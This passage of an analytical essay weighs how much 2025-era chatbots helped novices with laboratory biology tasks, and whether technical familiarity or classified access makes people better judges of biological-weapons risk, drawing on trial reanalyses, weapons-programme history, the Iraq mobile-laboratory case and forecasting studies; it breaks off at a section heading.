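The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that a higher proportion of the AI group completed each step in all but one case. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who completes a late step must usually have completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

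Success at the three core tasks was correlated, as it is across the stages in a risk model. If the tasks were independent, multiplying their success rates would give the share of participants who completed all three. This gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, far below the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. The gap is partly because only participants who had succeeded at the cell task could attempt the virus task, and probably also because the most able participants succeeded at several tasks.

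### What the null result excludes

A null result can mean that AI doesn't help or that the study was too small to detect the help it gives. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and superforecasters had also expected a substantial benefit. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few participants succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI.

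Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. If AI tripled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting the effect. If AI doubled the odds, raising the success rate to about 12%, the chance was only 36%.

The ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks after seeing the data. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that it helps at all.

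The result is more informative in absolute terms. A standard calculation from the raw counts puts the largest plausible gain at about seven percentage points, less than the ten-point rise assumed in Righetti's model. The trial therefore counts against that assumption for the average novice using mid-2025 models, and makes his more worrying scenario look less likely. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors.

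The trial rules out the idea that mid-2025 chatbots turned most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but an analyst can't treat the result as zero uplift, because it is also consistent with a doubling of the success rate.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, though Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. In the same group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks. But the participants had a ready-made laboratory, simplified tasks and all the necessary supplies, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. The 6.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many beginners could do something similar on their own.

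### Why the laboratory and the exam disagree

AI more than tripled accuracy on written tests but provided no clear benefit in the main laboratory comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computational and laboratory studies, which measure different abilities in different people against different baselines. However, the written and laboratory studies described here both used novices and similar models from 2025, so the difference in their results needs an explanation.

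One explanation is that text can't teach everything. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. As the trial went on, the people with AI came to find it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Experts also write the benchmark questions, so a question in VCT describes the problem precisely and includes the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. Many of Active Site's participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells, so limited use may not explain much.

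The models also gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any practical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of these people had also requested wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

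The success rate at the practical part of the DNA task may therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. If the models had guided all 60 people who requested materials to a workable choice, and 41% had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the DNA task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may have been more skilled in general. But it shows that a large share of the failures came from a problem that better models could fix, not from a lack of manual skill.

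Finally, completing a long sequence differs from answering a question because a single error can ruin weeks of laboratory work, so someone with good advice on most steps may still not finish. This is consistent with the AI group completing more steps but not more full sequences.

### Readings of an ageing trial

Sceptics find support in these results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that research on the subject was often speculative or used weak methods. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which no amount of reading can replace. Active Site's main result is what we would expect if Olvera is right. The internet group's success with cells is harder to explain on this view, since those beginners had no mentor either.

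Ho and Berg doubt that high scores on written tests show that amateurs can make weapons, but they also think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hand skill. Expert virologists don't usually treat hand skill as much more important than other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is judgement that a model can put into words. Ho and Berg found that the evidence available in mid-2025 couldn't rule out the danger.

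Others think the trial tested models that were too weak. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Companies have also come to expect more uplift. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. No published laboratory trial has tested that claim.

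The argument about outdated models is strong, because trials are slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of work, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The models its participants used at the start are now at least a year and a half old. Medical research has the same problem. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the typical randomised trial in that field tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the typical preprint.

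An old trial still provides a baseline for people without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement and shouldn't change much from year to year. It also shows how far written tests can mislead. Predictions of the laboratory result based on benchmark scores from early 2025 would have greatly overestimated uplift, and extrapolating from today's higher scores could lead to the same error. Newer models will probably do better if the earlier ones failed because they gave wrong advice, but they may not do much better if the problem was that models couldn't teach hand skills. The reanalysis makes wrong advice a more plausible explanation for the DNA task, but there is less evidence for the other two core tasks.

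Even trials that used the latest models could understate or overstate the risk. Real attackers might be more determined than paid volunteers, spend years rather than weeks, and have better tools built around the same models. But they would also need to find supplies, avoid attention and set up their own laboratory. Active Site's trial does not show how much models would help experts, who start with more skill and may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

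METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months and using benchmarks to monitor new models in between. The shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model for participants to use is relatively cheap. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

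As of early December 2026, no results from laboratory trials of newer models appear to have been published. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running trials for more capable models. Until results are available, analysts have to use their own judgement to adjust Active Site's 2025 estimate for better models. The 1.4-fold estimate for a typical task is probably too low for the best models of late 2026.

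## The argument that judging the risk takes technical familiarity

To adjust an old laboratory result for newer models, an analyst has to judge which mistakes a better chatbot would prevent, and some specialists doubt that people without laboratory experience can do this. Olvera argues that the people who understand biological weapons best mostly work in laboratories and government and don't write about them publicly. Advocacy groups fill the gap, and their incentives push them towards worst cases. The reasoning behind this complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

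1. The risk depends on which stages of an attack are hard.
2. People learn which stages are hard by doing the work.
3. Summaries written for outsiders leave that knowledge out.
4. So people who read only summaries can't estimate the risk well.

The first premise is easy to defend. In the earlier three-stage example, the success rates were 10%, 20% and 5%. AI that made success certain at one stage would multiply the risk by 10 at the first stage, by 5 at the second or by 20 at the third. An analyst who hears that AI has "solved" a stage can't tell which multiplier applies without knowing how hard that stage used to be.

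The other two premises are about how people learn, and most of the evidence for them comes from studies of weapons programmes.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to make them if designers stopped work without training successors. A later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), describes how some of the world's best physicists badly underestimated the difficulty of making the first atomic bomb. Several thought the design would be simple once the material was available. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth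 came from a decision to do extra processing on site, and much of the rest came from practical jobs that had looked trivial.

This is good evidence that theory alone is a poor guide to difficulty. It is also a problem for the familiarity argument, because the people who were wrong by a factor of about 80 were leading specialists in the relevant science who had not yet built a bomb. If they hadn't done the work, then neither has a virologist who has never worked on a weapon, and hardly anyone alive has. The second premise therefore has to refer to experience of similar but harmless work, which is a weaker qualification.

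Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook. But MacKenzie advises treating such testimony with caution, since some of it came from people who were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and an elite group whose jobs are under threat has reason to call its judgement irreplaceable.

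Programmes that started from someone else's documents provide better evidence, because it doesn't rely on designers' opinions of themselves. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the first American bomb, yet the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese design in 1982, but Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, thinks it made little difference to how fast Pakistan built its own bomb. The second American weapons laboratory had access to the first one's documents and still failed in its first two tests, though it was deliberately trying new designs. However, the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably doesn't stop it. The need for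 tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance of success within a given period, but a poor reason to put it near zero.

In biology, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the most detailed case. In her paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found that intangible factors held back small programmes, such as Aum Shinrikyo's, as much as large ones. These factors matter even more in covert programmes, because secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads. Her book of the same title, which draws on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes, concludes that development is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a government spends.

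These histories all predate capable chatbots, and AI may weaken one of the obstacles they describe. Members of a covert group can't safely ask an outside expert why something failed, but they can ask a model they run on their own computers. Techniques also get easier over time. Dennis writes that when one method of copying DNA was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", whereas laboratories now buy a machine. A specialist's sense of what is hard can therefore go out of date, especially if they left the laboratory years ago.

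The idea that only practitioners can judge technical work also has a political history. The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the concept of tacit knowledge in mid-twentieth-century Britain, partly to argue that governments should leave science alone because only people who had done research could understand it. His political motive doesn't make him wrong about skill, but it is a reason to check whether someone who uses the argument today is also defending a profession's independence.

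### The trailers in Iraq

People who think analysts need practical knowledge often cite the American search for mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The intelligence agencies made two mistakes, and only the second clearly supports the argument.

In October 2002 the agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities to produce them. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an official inquiry, almost everything they knew about the mobile facilities came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed on the results, which became nearly 100 American reports. The analysts who read them never interviewed him. They believed him largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically feasible. When overhead images showed a wall across the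 path he said the vehicles used, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The agencies called him "credible" in their estimate, apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken it as a judgement of his honesty.

Better technical knowledge would probably not have prevented this mistake, because a trained engineer is well equipped to invent a feasible design that no one has built. An article from the Federation of American Scientists raises the possibility that CIA officials were reassured by a similar vehicle that the United States had built, almost certainly to train its own soldiers. If so, they were treating proof that American engineers could build such a vehicle as evidence that Iraq had built one.

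The second mistake came after the invasion, when troops captured two suspicious trailers. According to Warrick, in *Bush's WMD claim belied report*, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent nine American and British civilian specialists to inspect them. Each had at least ten years' experience in a relevant skill. One later said that within four hours "it was clear to everyone that these were not biological labs", in a Washington Post account quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* The team sent its unanimous findings to Washington on 27 May 2003. The next day the CIA published a paper reflecting the views of its Washington analysts, who were "confident" that the trailers were for making biological weapons. On 29 May President Bush announced that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction. Official investigators later concluded that the trailers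 were almost certainly for making hydrogen, which Warrick says was for weather balloons.

The Jefferson Project's declassified *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003) shows how the specialists' experience helped. The team accepted that someone could modify the equipment to run the relevant process inefficiently, but pointed out that the same was true of almost any empty vessel. An inexperienced analyst might ask only whether the equipment *could* do the job, while someone who has done similar work also asks whether anyone would build it that way. The WMD Commission found the same error in the nuclear case, where analysts focused on whether certain aluminium tubes could help Iraq enrich uranium and set aside evidence that they suited rockets better. Analysts of AI risk make a similar mistake if they assume that because a model could help with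 one stage, its help would be enough.

However, technical experts disagreed about the trailers. Two teams of military experts had already examined them and concluded they were weapons laboratories. In early May The Washington Times (2003) quoted the Pentagon official Stephen Cambone as saying that American and British technical experts could see no other function for the first trailer. The nine specialists' report stayed secret, so members of the public who deferred to technical experts that month would have trusted the ones who were wrong. The case supports relying on people with specific, relevant experience, though outsiders often can't tell who has it. It also can't show how much the nine specialists' correct conclusion depended on their experience and how much on two days of close inspection.

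The US government drew the lesson that it needed more biologists. In 2006, partly on the WMD Commission's recommendation, officials set up a panel of outside life scientists to advise analysts. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies assess biological threats, thinks this repeats part of the original error. She argues in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013) that analysts already concentrate on things that are easy to list, such as published papers, materials and equipment. They neglect hands-on skill and the local conditions that make equipment work, so they conclude that the threat is growing rapidly. Vogel prefers a model based on long case studies of commercial biotechnology, in which innovations typically took about 35 years to become useful. That figure may not hold when AI does some of the research, but her remedy doesn't depend on it. Vogel, one of the main scholars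 behind the second premise, rejects the idea that technical people should judge the risk alone and wants teams that combine them with social scientists who study how skills spread.

### Being able to do it and knowing how hard it is

The argument's weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion. An outside analyst needs only an accurate idea of how many people have the skill, how long it takes to learn and how often those people fail. These facts are much easier to write down than the skill itself. An analyst who reads that nuclear weapons designers take "five years to become useful, ten to train fully" learns a great deal about how difficult the work is without learning how to do it. Most summaries leave out such facts but could include them without becoming hazardous.

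The analyst would need what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), call interactional expertise. People who have it can't do the work of a field, which takes contributory expertise, but they have talked with practitioners long enough to discuss the work competently and follow its disputes. Collins tested this on himself after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and one of the physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine other researchers in it tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

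A risk analyst could acquire interactional expertise from people who do harmless work. Virologists who make vaccines can explain which routine tasks take beginners months, what usually goes wrong and whether written advice helps, without discussing weapons. Few analysts can spend decades with a scientific community, though they may need much less time to learn roughly how hard a few tasks are. They can also learn only what specialists are willing to discuss. If specialists avoid the stages unique to an attack, an analyst may become fluent in vaccine production and still not know how hard those stages are.

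Collins's test also measured whether he could talk like a physicist, not whether he could give accurate probabilities. Contributory expertise does not guarantee accurate probabilities either, because a person can be excellent at a task but poor at estimating how often others will succeed at it.

### What laboratory experience can't tell an analyst

Even someone with perfect knowledge of every stage could estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds. A biosecurity expert told 80,000 Hours that much of the worry about misuse is overblown if malicious people are few or don't try very hard, but admitted having no good numbers on that. Laboratory work provides little evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder.

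Laboratory experience doesn't cover every stage of an attack either. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side. Specialists can still disagree enormously about the parts they do know, as the two experts Olvera interviewed did when they estimated how many Americans could misuse viral genomes.

Familiarity with biology has also been a poor guide to the pace of AI. Most respondents to the July 2025 survey were wrong by at least five years about when AI would match expert virologists at troubleshooting, and the result shocked Götting's own team. Götting later suggested that people call this kind of knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many separate facts and hold them in mind, whereas a language model can do so without it. If that is right, some of what specialists believe cannot be written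 down is already written down, scattered across thousands of documents. Specialists who correctly identify the stages people find hard would then still misjudge which stages AI can help with.

Specialists may also misjudge beginners. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), the psychologist Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions. They underestimated the time, presumably because their own skill had come to feel ordinary. Techniques meant to correct the bias had little effect. If biologists make the same mistake, they will overestimate how many beginners can succeed with a chatbot's help.

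Specialists sometimes underestimate beginners too. In Active Site's trial, the researchers overestimated how well beginners would do on the core tasks as a whole but underestimated how well they would do at growing human cells. A specialist who remembers a long apprenticeship may assume that everybody needs one. An outside analyst therefore shouldn't apply a standard correction to specialists' estimates, but can ask when the specialist last watched a beginner attempt the task.

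### The certainty trough

People's distance from the work affects their confidence as well as their accuracy. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie described what he called the certainty trough. The people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew the weak points in their own tests and were fairly uncertain. The missile's critics and supporters of rival weapons were very uncertain. The most confident people were those in between, who were committed to the missile and used the figures but had no part in producing them. They form the trough in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

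The Curveball affair fits the pattern well. A Defense Department officer who met Curveball was worried by his hangover and by his excellent English, which his handlers had said he didn't speak. A representative of the foreign intelligence service that interviewed him feared privately that he was a fabricator. The analysts who read the reports in Washington were confident, as were the senior officials who read the analysts' conclusions.

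Many outside analysts of AI risk are probably in the trough. People who write policy at AI companies, advise governments or fund biosecurity work rely on test results that others produced, and they often have a professional stake in the view that those results matter. SaferAI warned readers not to base decisions on its exact numbers, while a headline about the July 2025 survey stated a conditional estimate as fact. Analysts who distrust AI companies altogether are more likely to be on the far side of the trough, doubting the evidence without necessarily knowing its specific faults.

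MacKenzie's trough describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. Myanna Lahsen, in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), found that some scientists who built climate models were less alert to the models' faults than colleagues who worked mainly with observations. People can become attached to what they make. No one was closer to the evidence than the nine specialists in Iraq, and they were certain within hours. The trough also describes only confidence, and a hesitant person can be wrong as easily as a confident one. For an analyst, the trough is mainly a reason to ask the people who ran a test how much they trust it, and to widen the range of the estimate if they sound less sure than the report citing them implies.

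### Whether concrete detail improves judgement

Even if summaries leave out something important, reading the full technical account may not lead to a better estimate of the risk. Psychological evidence suggests that concrete detail changes people's estimates but doesn't always improve them.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, says that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

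P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways an event could happen usually makes it seem more likely. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% probability that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. Others estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

Suppose an analyst assigns a support of 1 to "a catastrophic attack" and 99 to "no catastrophic attack", so the estimated probability of an attack is 1%. The analyst then reads about three routes to an attack and finds each as convincing as the original phrase. Support for an attack rises to 3 and the probability to 2.9%, even if the analyst already knew that all three routes existed.

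Professional forecasters can make a similar mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some of the participants at a forecasting conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The first group's typical estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to picture by giving it a cause.

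Deliberately imagining an event can have the same effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to succeed. But a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. A technical account that a reader can barely follow might therefore make an attack seem less probable, because the attack is hard to picture.

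In the Iraq case, Curveball's precise descriptions were one of the main reasons analysts believed him, as support theory predicts. *'Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death'* (Vogel, 2008) argues that the way officials presented the mobile laboratories also contributed to the public's misunderstanding, and mentions the dramatic images in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

Abstract summaries can bias analysts' estimates too, because people neglect what a summary leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several large branches, which should have raised that share to about 47%, but people who saw the shortened diagram raised it only to 14%. Professional mechanics did better but still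 allowed too little for the missing causes. An outside analyst whose summary omits some routes to an attack will probably underestimate those routes in the same way, even if the summary is labelled incomplete.

Adding detail raises an estimate and omitting it lowers it, so either can improve accuracy, depending on whether the analyst started too low or too high. The experiments can't show which is true for catastrophic misuse, but they do suggest describing failure in as much detail as success. One 80,000 Hours interviewee contrasts the exciting story, in which someone builds a devastating weapon in a garage in two months, with a more realistic version that takes two years, costs a great deal, meets constant obstacles and probably ends in arrest. An analyst who reads only the exciting story adds support only to the success side of the formula. The realistic version is just as concrete and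 contains nothing that would help an attacker.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading hazardous material makes risk estimates more accurate. Researchers could run a fairly simple, safe version by randomly giving analysts either a summary or a full technical account of a harmless laboratory trial, asking them to predict its unpublished results, and seeing which group came closer.

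### Where the argument holds

The first premise holds for one part of the estimate, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The second is partly right, because practice does reveal difficulties that theory misses, but that knowledge goes out of date and almost nobody has practised every stage. The third is true of many existing summaries, though reporting failure rates and training times would fix most of the problem.

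The conclusion that judging the risk takes technical familiarity is therefore too broad. An analyst without that familiarity will struggle to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, whether a proxy test resembles the real task or how often a beginner would complete a particular practical stage. The analyst should get estimates on those questions from someone with recent, specific experience. But the argument doesn't show that specialists are better at estimating how many people will try, how fast AI will improve or whether governments will enforce safeguards.

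The value of a specialist's help depends on how uncertain those other factors are. Suppose an outsider's estimates of the hardest stage and of the number of attempts could each be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 26. A specialist who narrows the estimate for the stage to within a factor of two reduces that only to about 11, because the number of attempts is still as uncertain. If the outsider already knew the number of attempts almost exactly, the same help would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of ten to a factor of two. Technical familiarity may therefore improve estimates of cyber risk, where attempts leave a large record, more than estimates of biological risk, where people most often insist on it.

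## Whether insiders have forecast better than outsiders

If access to secret information or laboratory experience makes people better judges of risk, their forecasts should be more accurate than outsiders' when checked against known outcomes. No forecasting record covers a catastrophic attack. The best available records cover world politics, a laboratory trial and the progress of AI, and the last two are directly relevant to estimates of misuse.

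### The 30% claim

The most famous comparison favours outsiders. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021), superforecasters were "over 30% more accurate" than US intelligence analysts who forecast the same events with access to classified information. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, has an interest in this claim, and the evidence for it is weaker than the quoted figure suggests.

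The data come from two projects of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of forecasters and each year named the top 2% "superforecasters".

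IARPA also helped set up a prediction market on the government's classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a share that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. The classified market used points instead of money. It attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

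Seth Goldstein, the tournament's manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They used Brier scores, which square the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. On the usual scale for these tournaments, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The classified market scored 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would score 0.23 by always assigning the right answer a probability of 66%, and 0.15 by always assigning it 73%.

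The 30% figure is older than these results. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published it in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar claim of "25 or 30 percent", but describes it as the whole project's lead over the classified market, not the superforecasters' lead over analysts.

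### Different ways of combining forecasts

The consultancy Arb Research reviewed the evidence and called the popular version of the claim a misconception. The main objection in its review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), is that Goldstein's team compared forecasts combined in different ways. The analysts' forecasts were market prices. The outsiders' best method, "All Surveys Logit", took the latest forecasts from selected people, gave more weight to those with better records, and then extremised the result, pushing the combined probability towards 0% or 100%.

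Extremising can improve a group's score without anyone knowing more. Suppose a group's average forecast is 70% on questions where the answer turns out to be yes 85% of the time. The group is too cautious, perhaps because each member holds only part of the evidence, and its expected Brier score is 0.30. Squaring the odds raises the forecast to about 84% and improves the expected score by 15%, to 0.255. Analysts' forecasts might have improved as much if they had also been extremised.

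But the outsiders also had a prediction market, and technicalities and Yagudin report that it performed about as well as the classified one. A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. The outsiders therefore beat, matched or lost to the analysts depending on how the researchers combined the outsiders' forecasts.

The winning method also had two smaller advantages. Goldstein's team picked it after seeing the results, although several alternatives were within 2% of it. The scoring rule also rewarded slightly inflated probabilities on questions that could close early, which gave the outsiders who answered polls, but not the traders in either market, an incentive to inflate their forecasts.

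The study also didn't test superforecasters alone, because All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed this to Arb, though a 2017 paper by Mellers and others had described the result as a victory for superforecasters.

In Good Judgment's reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has directly comparable data and that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. But they point out that the project ran a market for superforecasters the following year and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit. If All Surveys Logit beat the classified market by 34.7% one year and was matched by a superforecaster market the next, superforecasters might well have beaten the analysts if both groups had used markets.

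This is a reasonable inference, but it links two years with different questions, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal. It also compares the best 2% of a large group of outsiders with analysts who hadn't been selected for accuracy. A fairer comparison would have used the best 2% of the analysts.

The analysts weren't necessarily experts on the questions, either. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the Arb review, suggests that a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Ruhl also thinks that access to secret information could have made the analysts' forecasts worse, because people tend to give such information too much weight, a bias called the secrecy heuristic.

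A comparison within the government avoids the problem of unequal access to classified information, because both sides had it. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked readers to turn the wording of 41 intelligence reports into probabilities, then compared these with prices in a classified prediction market. The market was more accurate, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that the traders had chosen to take part and were probably better than average at forecasting. The reports' measured accuracy also depended on who read them, since individual readers' scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362.

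Together, these studies make it unlikely that classified access gave analysts a large advantage on ordinary political questions, but they don't rule out a small one. Outsiders are probably at a greater disadvantage when judging dangerous AI capabilities, because the most relevant evidence may exist only in a company's private test results, whereas much of the evidence about an election or a border dispute is public.

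### Virologists and the laboratory trial

Inside knowledge includes laboratory experience as well as classified access, and the familiarity argument is mostly about laboratory experience. Parry and colleagues tested more directly whether that experience helps with forecasting. Before Active Site published the results of its trial of novices with and without chatbots, they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

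| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All the groups overestimated the novices, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off. The trial's small size doesn't explain their error. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, far below the virologists' forecast of 40%.

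The differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant. For the AI group's success rate, the test comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave *p* = 0.24. The test comparing virologists with everyone else gave *p* = 0.065. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time. The order is probably right, but a second survey could reverse it.

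The virologists also mainly misjudged people rather than AI. They overestimated the internet group's success by more than 23 percentage points, but expected AI to add only 10 points, compared with the superforecasters' 8. In relative terms, they expected less uplift than the superforecasters, whose medians imply that AI would double the chance of success, while the virologists' imply that it would make success 1.3 times as likely. The actual ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were arguably closer on the question that matters most for AI policy.

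The curse of expertise predicts this pattern, since skilled people tend to forget how hard their work is for beginners. The pattern also counts against the familiarity argument, because specialists should have the clearest advantage on questions like how often beginners complete a practical task, and here they seem to have had none. A virologist who regularly trains beginners might do better, but Parry and colleagues do not report results for such people separately.

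### From a trial result to a risk estimate

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second survey after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The threshold for a large outbreak was 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, and the estimates include accidents.

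The answers also moved much closer together. The trial's results may have resolved some disagreements, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so some may just have moved towards the group.

Parry and colleagues separately examined the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median risk estimate was lower than the full group's, at 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. But the middle half of their original answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so people who predicted the trial well still disagreed widely about the risk.

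The survey is most useful to an outside analyst for converting trial results into risk estimates. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of the AI group succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

Risk rises much more slowly than success in these answers. They roughly fit a simple formula in which about a third of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed:

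annual risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.1% × (success rate with AI ÷ 5%)

This gives 0.3% at a success rate of 5%, 0.7% at 25% and 1.2% at 50%. Respondents didn't necessarily reason this way, but the fixed part makes sense because some of the risk comes from accidents and state weapons programmes, and neither depends much on whether a beginner with a chatbot can complete laboratory tasks.

Risk rises more steeply in Righetti's model, where a ten-point rise in laboratory success, together with help in planning, raises the annual risk almost sevenfold. This is partly because Righetti leaves out states and accidents, and assumes that AI also makes most people more likely to attempt an attack. Neither conversion from laboratory success to risk has been checked against outcomes.

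The respondents expected slow progress. Their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had just learned that they had been too optimistic about mid-2025 models, so they may have overcorrected. A single new trial would be a good test of their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

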